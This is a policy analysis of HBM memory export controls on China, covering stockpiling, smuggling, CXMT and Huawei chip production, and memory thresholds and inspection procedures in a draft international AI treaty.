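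The storage density of a stack is its total capacity divided by its area. One SK Hynix HBM3 die has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit of 0.288, but a stack of eight reaches 1.28. The published text gives the threshold in gigabits, while an explanatory note measures capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. The same stack has a density of 0.16 gigabytes per square millimetre, so an exporter that compared this figure with 0.288 would wrongly conclude that the stack was below the limit.

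### Effective dates and later changes

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM control until 31 December. Stacks that were already in transit on 6 January 2025 under an actual order could still be delivered without a licence until 3 February, 63 days after the rule was announced.

BIS delayed the licence requirement for HBM to give companies time to classify their products and prepare. It required immediate compliance with another part of the same rule, on software keys, and could have done the same for HBM, exempting only shipments already in transit. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile.

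The rule also came with a temporary licence that lets companies from outside China and the other D:5 countries continue some assembly, testing and distribution work in those countries. It mainly covers products for customers elsewhere, although HBM inside products that are not on the list of advanced computing items can go to any destination. Covington found an apparent drafting error in the licence, which waives the requirement for AI processors but refers to the wrong paragraph for HBM. Read literally, it gives HBM exporters no relief.

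BIS's main later change to the surrounding rules was its January 2026 policy on finished chips. In February 2026, AI Frontiers still described the December 2024 controls on separate HBM stacks as current, and called for BIS to extend them to more equipment. As published, the temporary licence for HBM expires on 31 December 2026.

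## Enforcing a memory control: what happened after December 2024

Nobody has published a count of the HBM that has reached China since the December 2024 rule. The evidence varies widely in strength and consists of analysts' estimates, press reports citing unnamed sources, and what is known about the memory in Huawei's chips.

### Stockpiling before the deadline

US officials signalled for about nine months that a control on HBM was coming. In that time, Huawei and the internet company Baidu bought 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance date. AI Frontiers reports that the combined 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

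The figures come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) gave the total of 13 million stacks, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) broke it down. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the last month, and the other 1.6 million came from other suppliers and by other routes. Samsung therefore sold 4.4 million stacks before that month, not 6 million.

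A 910C carries eight stacks, and 13 million ÷ 8 is about 1.6 million. That division assumes that Huawei got every stack and that every package worked. Epoch AI makes a more careful estimate in its 2026 analysis of Huawei's production:

1. At 16 GB each, 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with 128 GB each. If one package in five failed, that used about 122 million GB.
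3. The remaining 45 million GB or so was enough for another 280,000 910Cs in 2026.

On the same assumptions, the whole stockpile would have given Huawei about a million 910Cs rather than 1.6 million.

A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung or SK Hynix inside, which is good evidence that a stockpile existed. Its size is less certain. AI Frontiers and Epoch AI use the same total as SemiAnalysis but offer no separate count, so they don't independently confirm it. Estimates of how fast Huawei used the memory also differ widely. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a US government figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025 and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI put Huawei's output at about 800,000.

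If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, the delay in compliance substantially weakened the control. At Epoch AI's failure rate, the 7 million stacks from the last month would be enough for 700,000 910Cs, nearly as many chips as Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in all of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026. On either forecast, Huawei had at least a year of production before the control took full effect.

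### Diversion and black-market prices

Some HBM has reportedly entered China through the exclusion for packages that are mainly processors. Exporters shipped the memory in such packages, and buyers in China removed it for use in other chips.

Patel and colleagues made the allegation in April 2025, naming CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in the region, and Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. Their public evidence was indirect because it rested on a jump in CoAsia's revenue just after the control took effect. Faraday denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei, and its president said nobody could recover the memory, TechRadar (2026) reports. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, though they thought other smuggling might continue.

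Epoch AI used the same companies' revenue to estimate volumes. It counted all revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converted it to memory at $15 per GB. This gave enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". A distributor's revenue also rises when memory gets more expensive, so during a shortage some of the revenue counted as smuggling may come from higher prices. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would mean half as much memory.

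In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* brought the trade back into the news. It draws on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know the company's supply chain. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. TechRadar points out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Together with the 2025 allegation, the report is reasonable evidence that memory is diverted, but it gives almost no indication of how much.

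A broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year before, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*. An HBM3E stack holds 24 to 36 GB, so that is $111 to $167 per GB. Counterpoint expects the newer HBM4 to sell for about $32 per GB. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), based on a trade press report, also found Chinese chip companies paying several times what international buyers pay.

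A gap that large suggests that Chinese buyers want more HBM than they can get, as one would expect if the control works. The worldwide memory shortage is unlikely to explain all of it, because ordinary contract prices for HBM3E were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But the price is weak evidence of how much HBM reaches China. It could rise because fewer stacks arrive, or because Huawei has used up its stockpile and more buyers are competing for a steady or even growing supply. Smugglers also charge for their legal risk and for stacks damaged on the way. The $4,000 figure itself comes from one anonymous broker, and the market has no published prices to check it against.

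Some buyers may be able to afford the broker's price. A 950DT uses four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at that price. Epoch AI assumed the finished chip sells for about $20,000, which would leave little for the processor, packaging and profit. But AsiaAI.FYI lists a new price of 250,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000.

### Chinese HBM production

CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, The Information reported in August, citing two people familiar with the matter (The Standard, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. The Investor noted in September that none of the three companies had publicly confirmed this. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) dates the delivery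 of engineering samples to October.

Most of CXMT's HBM3E output is unusable. The original source for its yield, the share of products that work, is a Reuters report of 28 October that cites unnamed people. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E несмотря на низкий выход* (2026) quotes the Reuters figure as just over 20%. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of about 30% for making the dies and 70% for later steps such as stacking, which multiply to 21%. The range of 20 to 30% in other reports may therefore mix the overall yield with that of the first stage.

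EconoTimes compares CXMT's yield with roughly 70% at SK Hynix but gives no source. The SK Hynix figure needs some caution, since 70% is also CXMT's reported yield for the later steps. If the SK Hynix figure is correct, CXMT uses about 3.3 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each working stack of the same size. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT's product performs closer to HBM3 than to HBM3E.

A yield this low would normally delay a launch. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's decision to go ahead anyway to China's memory shortage and restrictions on equipment imports. High prices make it easier to profit from memory that is expensive to make, so low yields limit CXMT's volume more than its willingness to produce.

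Analysts disagreed widely about how much HBM China would make in 2026:

| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026 | AI chips it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | about 2 million stacks from CXMT | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | about 7 million units | about 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 1 million stacks in finished Huawei chips | 240,000 950DTs, with four stacks each |

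AI Frontiers calls its 7 million units "dies" but counts each one as a whole stack when it calculates the number of chips. With a 70% packaging yield and eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks would supply about 610,000 chips. If the units were single dies in stacks of eight, they would supply only about 77,000 chips.

Timing explains some of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Most of the growth therefore reaches customers in 2027. These two assumptions alone cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

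The outcome looks closer to the lower forecasts, and may be below all of them. Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The forecast of seven million stacks now looks far too high, although nobody has published production figures to check it against.

China's HBM technology has advanced faster than its production volume. GDN Online had reported that Huawei aimed to produce HBM2 with Chinese partners by 2026. In October 2025, Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. A year later, CXMT was sampling HBM3E.

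### The memory in Huawei's chips

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, because it would run out of HBM. They expected fewer than a million without more foreign memory. Epoch AI instead estimates that production rose from 800,000 to 1.5 million, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations. It divides the total by source of memory:

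| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4 TB/s |

Huawei got around the shortage by designing the 950PR, a chip for prefill that needs no HBM, and it saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI infers the 950PR's type of memory from the chip's bandwidth and from a picture showing the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. It thinks CXMT could have supplied the memory.

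On these figures, the 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's chips in 2026 but less than a third of their total bandwidth. The number of chips with HBM fell slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000. Huawei still made more processors under the control, but the control seems to have left many of them with slower memory, making them less suited to decode. The split is a model's estimate, and only the total has some outside support.

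Huawei also sells HBM under its own brand, but Downing notes that the company does not say who makes it, so the brand name doesn't prove that China can produce the memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT uses stacks from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, as well as some smuggled stacks. A teardown could show who made the memory, as one did for the 910C.

Stan, citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. If that is true, Huawei does not expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs soon. Like the black-market price, the claim comes from unnamed people, which weakens it.

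### Using memory in other countries

A company can also use HBM without importing it, by renting chips in a foreign data centre. It sends prompts or training data and receives text or model weights, while the heavy traffic between memory and processor stays inside the chip's package. In the earlier single-user example, an H100 reads 3.35 TB each second to produce 48 tokens. Those tokens are a few hundred bytes of text, which any internet connection can carry.

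In December 2025 McGuire wrote that US rules let Chinese companies rent, but not own, American AI chips through cloud services. Patel and colleagues reported that China's ByteDance could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google, and had trained its Seed models in the United States. They thought renting out chips was safer for the United States than exporting them, because a provider can cut off access and inspectors can check chips more easily in Malaysia than in China. They also expected China to keep most of its data at home, so Chinese companies would still need chips in China.

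The United States restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026) reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. This estimate comes from unnamed sources, and it doesn't isolate the value of the memory because it concerns computing in general.

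The rule was barely two weeks old in early December, so it was too early for evidence of its effects. It is harder to enforce than a control on memory stacks, because inspectors need the data centre's customer records, and a customer may rent through a company in another country. If regulators measure "significant computing power" by arithmetic alone, the rule will have the same gap as the chip thresholds that the H20 stayed below.

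### Should the controls be tighter?

AI Frontiers and SemiAnalysis want the United States to add CXMT to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters generally can't supply without a licence. BIS added 140 companies in December 2024 but left out CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. BIS reportedly considered listing CXMT again in 2025, but seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks with China.

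Supporters of tighter controls argue that memory is the limit on China's chip production. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with about 300,000 from the supply they expected. They also note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but not its controls on lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon. The calculation depends on optimistic assumptions about China's processor factories, so China's request may be better evidence that memory is the limit.

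Equipment matters because CXMT already has the factories. It can process about 300,000 wafers of DRAM a month, and Patel and colleagues estimate that less than half of that capacity could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But in 2025 CXMT lacked the machines to convert its production lines. Epoch AI lists several gaps in the controls on such machines. The controls cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical connections but not Tokyo Electron's, and they don't cover machines for cutting wafers into dies, bonding the dies together or checking their alignment.

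New restrictions might come too late. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027. Patel and colleagues add that older stacking machines are slower but almost as cheap to use, and that Chinese packaging companies could do the stacking if CXMT could not. They therefore want equipment controls to cover all of China. But CXMT's low yields suggest that it needs more than machines, and further restrictions on servicing and parts could make those yields harder to improve.

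Critics of the controls argue that they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, and can point to CXMT's quick progress to HBM3E samples. If Huawei still wants Korean memory at smugglers' prices, it would presumably buy more at normal prices without the control, and CXMT would have to compete with better products. The control gives CXMT customers who will accept expensive memory from an inexperienced supplier, and their orders help it improve. *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Huawei and CXMT will both present research at a leading chip conference in February 2027, though a research paper does not guarantee volume production.

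Other causes could explain much of this progress. A Chinese state fund that started in May 2024, before the HBM rule, invested $2 billion in CXMT. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) traces the company's new resources for HBM to its profits from the memory shortage. That shortage would have raised DRAM prices with or without the control. The critics are probably right that the control increases demand for Chinese HBM, but nobody has shown how much faster CXMT has advanced as a result.

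Even with rapid progress, China would need years to close the HBM gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provided to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, the chips it produced in 2028 would have about 1% of the combined arithmetic speed of Nvidia's and 3.2% of the combined memory bandwidth. Slow processors, a result of the separate controls on lithography, would account for more of the difference by then, so tightening the HBM control would probably achieve less than it would now.

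The other objection is that controls cost allied companies sales. For memory makers the loss was real in 2024, when the 7 million stacks Samsung sold in the last month were probably worth over $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers. By 2026 the loss mattered much less, because HBM was scarce and Samsung's share of HBM revenue had more than doubled in a year when it could not legally sell separate stacks to Chinese chipmakers.

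Equipment makers have more to lose. Patel and colleagues report that several important Japanese suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China. Orders from elsewhere might replace some of those sales, since SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories through 2030. But Japan would still have to accept the risk of lost sales, and AI Frontiers notes that Japanese law gives the government less power to block exports to a particular company than the US government has. The United States could instead end Japan's exemption from the US equipment rule, but AI Frontiers recommends this only as a last resort.

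## Counting memory under an international agreement

Export controls limit what other countries can buy, whereas states in an international agreement would limit themselves. Each state would therefore have to count the memory it already owns and let its rivals check the figure. No government has accepted such a limit, but researchers have drafted an agreement that contains one.

### The draft agreement

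Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full treaty text with commentary on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The draft treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

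The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than developers used for several models already on the market. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need inspectors' approval. Because outsiders can't directly observe how many operations a run uses, the draft also limits hardware. Any group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" and must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job.

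The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

According to the commentary, memory matters less than operations per second, which is reasonable for pre-training because arithmetic is mostly what limits it. But the draft also lets its technical body restrict the memory bandwidth at which chips run, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. This restriction would mainly slow inference. In the Falcon-180B example, an H100 could lose about three-quarters of its memory bandwidth before the matrix multiplication slowed down, while decode would fall to about a quarter of its speed. Restricting the network between chips, which the draft also allows, separates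 inference from training much better.

### Adding a limit of 1,280 GB

Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could stay below a compute-only threshold by splitting a training run among many small sites. The memory at each site then limits how large a model the developer can train efficiently. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, therefore proposes requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. The compute limit would stay, and a cluster that exceeded either limit would have to be registered.

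To apply the rule, an owner divides 1,280 GB by one chip's memory, divides 16 by the chip's H100-equivalents, and rounds both results down. The smaller number is the most chips the owner can keep together without registering them.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips under the memory limit | Most chips under the compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 9 | 16 |
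| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 5 | 12 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 13 | 106 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | 6 | 7 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 40 | 17 |

A tenth H200 would bring the total to 1,410 GB, so the owner would have to register, although ten H200s are well below the compute limit. The two limits differ most for the H20, because its slow processor adds little to the compute total. Google's TPU v6e reaches the compute limit first, so a memory limit can't replace the compute limit.

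Rahman used a simulation to estimate the effect on a developer trying to avoid registration. The largest model that fits at one unregistered site falls from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The developer needs about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP costs about 50% more.

The figure of 91 billion is plausible, since 1,280 GB holds 80 billion weights at the 16 bytes per weight that training typically takes. The other two estimates are less certain. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large. A later public run with 72 billion weights went better in several respects than the simulation's assumptions, so evasion may be easier than these figures suggest.

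A 50% higher cost would not stop a government or a rich company. The extra sites matter more, because each one involves purchases, buildings and staff that could reveal the project. Rahman rates the memory limit as moderately effective against states and private groups. A chip registry that also checks locations gets the same rating against states and a higher one against private groups.

Rahman's paper gives a different threshold when discussing the burden on owners, stating that only clusters with at least 4,000 GB of HBM, usually 17 or more chips, would have to register. Seventeen H100s have 1,360 GB, which fits the 1,280 GB threshold, but 4,000 GB would take 50 of them. The 4,000 GB figure is probably a mistake.

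Rahman describes the draft agreement as counting only computing speed, but its current text also covers clusters with more "accelerator memory" than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). MIRI appears to have adopted the amendment.

The limit would affect more owners than Rahman suggests. The paper points out that a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. But eight MI325Xs have 2,048 GB, so their owner would have to register them because of their memory, although they equal only about 10.5 H100s in compute. Eight GB200s exceed both limits. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller purchases. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the cluster size at once, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. This suits a sudden need to lower the limit, but raising it to spare ordinary owners would take the normal procedure, in which either leading country can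 block a change.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving memory out of the trigger because memory measures are too complex and variable for a clear threshold. They would use these measures only to inform later checks. Their examples are memory operations per second and arithmetic intensity. The objection is convincing for arithmetic intensity, which changes with the model and the number of users, but weaker for memory capacity, which is a fixed number on a chip's specification sheet.

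### A counting procedure

Inspectors could keep accounts for memory much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium:

memory unaccounted for = opening stock + production − registered memory − exempt memory − destroyed memory

Measuring every term except production requires finding or examining chips that have already left the factory. The draft agreement would monitor each stage from the fabrication of HBM to the installation of finished chips, but leaves the methods to an annex. A workable procedure could combine five sources of information.

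**Declarations by memory makers** would come first, with each company reporting how many stacks it made, their capacity and bandwidth, and who bought them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar registry for finished AI chips, in which inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs documents and buyers' records. Reports from three companies would cover nearly all HBM production. The count would depend mostly on South Korea, even though the draft gives the leading role to the United States and China.

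The rest depends mostly on how openly China reports, since Huawei does not name the maker of the HBM it sells. Declarations should give total gigabytes as well as the number of pieces, so that nobody confuses single dies with finished stacks.

**Reconciliation at packaging plants** shows whether the stacks ended up in declared chips. The plant reports the stacks it received, the chips it shipped and the stacks it scrapped. The 1% tolerance in the US rule of December 2024 would be loose for a treaty that limits clusters to 1,280 GB. A plant that receives 600,000 stacks for H200s could lose 6,000 of them without an investigation. That is enough for 1,000 chips with 141,000 GB in total, or 110 clusters at the limit.

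Much more could be hidden in scrap. If 30% of the packages fail, as AI Frontiers assumes for Chinese AI chips, the same plant has 180,000 stacks in its waste, and some of them may still work. The draft deals with this by treating broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. It also bans salvaging components without permission, which would outlaw the reported removal of HBM from packages in China.

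The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for watching factories this closely. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years, and to weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Memory stacks are far easier to hide in a truck than a missile is, and Scher and colleagues note that a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do.

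**Chip registers** record where the memory goes next. Under the draft, each state has 120 days to list its covered clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and must update the list at least every 90 days. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The list does not have to include memory capacity. Inspectors could look up the capacity of a standard chip but not of a custom version, so a drafter should add this requirement.

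Chips sold before the agreement are the weakest part of the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete public knowledge of chip ownership and location is. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. If a state left 100,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each off its register, they would have enough memory for 6,250 clusters at the limit.

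Clusters below the limit leave another gap, because their owners don't have to report them. Ten thousand owners with 1,280 GB each would legally hold as much memory as 160,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to estimate this total from sales records, and an error could hide a diversion.

**Sample tests** check that chips match their declarations. A laboratory can measure capacity and bandwidth, as it does for exports under the January 2026 rule. One possible deception is to fit larger stacks. Replacing the 24 GB stacks in an H200 with 36 GB ones would add half as much memory again, perhaps with no visible difference. The number of tests matters a great deal:

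chance of missing every false chip = (1 − share of false chips)^(number tested)

If 1% of the chips in a large shipment are falsely declared, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 5% of the time, and if 0.1% are, it misses them 74% of the time. Testing can therefore catch systematic false declarations, but it could easily miss a few altered chips. These figures hold only if inspectors choose the sample and nobody has disabled part of the memory in software for the test.

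**Inspection** has to find what the other steps miss. At declared sites, inspectors can count chips and seal spare ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this for nuclear material, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that monitoring hardware for AI, like the agency's seals and cameras, should reveal tampering, since making it impossible is unrealistic. The H100 already has counters that record memory accesses, which might let inspectors check remotely whether a chip is in use. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's control software. Secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

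Memory at undeclared sites is much harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Those chips hold 800,000 GB, 625 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues expect searches to become quite difficult below 100 chips. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, purchase records and short-notice inspections. Rahman cites a precedent of 18 short-notice inspections a year between the United States and Russia, which is far too few to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

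Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips stops working before production tracking does. The count would therefore improve with time if inspectors tracked new production well, because AI chips typically last only a few years and the unregistered stock from before the agreement would gradually matter less. Starting late would make the count worse, because each year adds millions of chips that nobody tracked from the factory.

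### Memory outside an HBM limit

Rahman's proposal counts HBM, while the draft agreement counts "accelerator memory" and does not define it. Whether several other kinds of memory count depends on which wording is used.

The table compares them under two possible definitions. The first counts gigabytes of memory of any type, up to 1,280 GB. The second counts total memory bandwidth, up to 53.6 TB/s, the combined bandwidth of 16 H100s. Neither includes the separate compute limit.

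| Type of memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Most units within 1,280 GB | Most units within 53.6 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 9 | 11 |
| SRAM on the processor | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 29 | 0 |
| High-bandwidth flash | Simulated chip with eight stacks | 4,096 GB | 12.8 TB/s | 0 | 4 |
| Custom stacked DRAM | One stack of Huawei's planned design (estimate) | up to 20 GB | 4.1 TB/s | 64 | 13 |
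| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 40 | 29 |
| Unified memory | Apple M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 2 | 65 |

Counting gigabytes seems least suitable for **SRAM**. The WSE-3 is a processor the size of a silicon wafer, and its SRAM is thousands of times as fast as an H100's memory. An HBM limit would not cover it, and a general capacity limit would allow 29 of them. A cluster of 29 would exceed the compute limit, but that limit is less effective against designs like Groq's LPX, which do little arithmetic relative to their bandwidth. The ratios given by Tschand and colleagues imply that LPX-type chips at the compute limit would have about 72 times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s.

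Small capacity limits what an owner can do with that speed. Tschand and colleagues found that the weights and caches of a large model processing long texts would not fit in SRAM even across a full rack of chips. They therefore pair the SRAM chips with Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose HBM holds the growing caches. That HBM would count under either definition.

**High-bandwidth flash**, the stacked flash memory that Ju and colleagues simulated, has the opposite problem. Son, Park and colleagues (2026) use the manufacturer Sandisk's projection of 512 GB and 1.6 TB/s per stack in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*. The HBM4 stacks they compare it with have the same bandwidth but only 36 GB. In their simulations, running either of two large Llama models took at least four chips with HBM but only one with flash.

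Those results depend on a speed that flash has not reached. Son and colleagues report speeds of 87 and 262 GB/s for two existing fast designs with 16 dies each, and estimate that a stack based on current technology would reach 350 GB/s. At that speed, a chip could leave up to 95% of its flash capacity unused because it could not read data fast enough for its users. A limit on gigabytes would then treat the chip as much more capable than it is.

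Flash is also poorly suited to training. Its simulated write speed is 1% of its read speed, and a block of the most durable type wears out after about 100,000 writes. Meta's large Llama run updated its weights about every six seconds, so flash that stored them would reach 100,000 writes in a week, unless the system had spare capacity to spread the wear. An agreement could exclude flash for now if it covered only training, but not if it also covered inference.

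**Custom stacked DRAM** creates problems for both the definition and the counting procedure. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), the stack Huawei plans to present at the February 2027 chip conference has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. At the HBM4 standard's speed per connection, it would move about 4.1 TB/s. Its five layers would hold at most 20 GB if each stored as much as a layer of the largest standard HBM4 stack. A treaty that defined HBM by the industry standard might not cover this stack.

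Other designs don't use a separate memory stack beside the processor. Downing (2026) reports in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* that PieceMakers, a Taiwanese company, bonds DRAM directly to the processor and expects to ship the product in 2027. Sohail (2026) reports in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* that CXMT is also turning to custom stacked DRAM because US sanctions block its access to HBM tools. The Chinese company DFSX has announced the DF1000, which combines stacked DRAM with a processor about half as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) says that DFSX relies entirely on Chinese suppliers.

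If these products succeed, declarations by HBM makers will no longer cover most fast memory. Inspectors would have to follow DRAM wafers to the plants that bond them to processors. That would be a much larger task, because the same DRAM factories supply phones, PCs and servers.

**GDDR and unified memory** are already in products sold in ordinary shops. Rahman sees it as an advantage that an HBM limit exempts film studios whose computers use GDDR. Exempting the RTX 5090 does little harm, because 40 of these cards would exceed the compute limit anyway. Unified memory, which a computer's main and graphics processors share, is harder to classify. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop chip from 2025, can have 512 GB, so a strict reading of "accelerator memory" would require a small office with three such computers to register, even though each reads its memory at only a quarter of the H100's speed.

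A performance-based definition could avoid most of these errors. It would count all memory that an AI processor can read above a minimum speed, whatever the technology. With the 1,400 GB/s threshold from the bills in Congress, the rule would include the H20, the RTX 5090, SRAM chips and fast flash, but exclude the M3 Ultra and the main memory of ordinary servers. A second limit on a cluster's total bandwidth would cover SRAM designs with little capacity.

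The US rule of December 2024 uses bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area. This measure would not work well in an international agreement, because DRAM bonded to a processor, or SRAM inside one, has no separate area to divide by. Bandwidth per chip avoids that problem, but a laboratory would have to test unfamiliar designs, and the parties would have to agree on how to run the test. Capacity is easier to declare and check, so the most practical treaty would probably keep the 1,280 GB limit for HBM and similar DRAM and use the bandwidth limit for everything else.

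## Judging which risks a memory limit reaches and a training-compute cap misses

A memory limit is worthwhile only if a shortage of memory would curb a danger that simpler rules don't already curb. The simpler rules are a training-compute cap and a limit on how many chips, or H100-equivalents, an owner can have.

### Training compute as a guide to capability

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are based on the assumption that more capable models take more compute to train. US chip export controls are based on much the same idea, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

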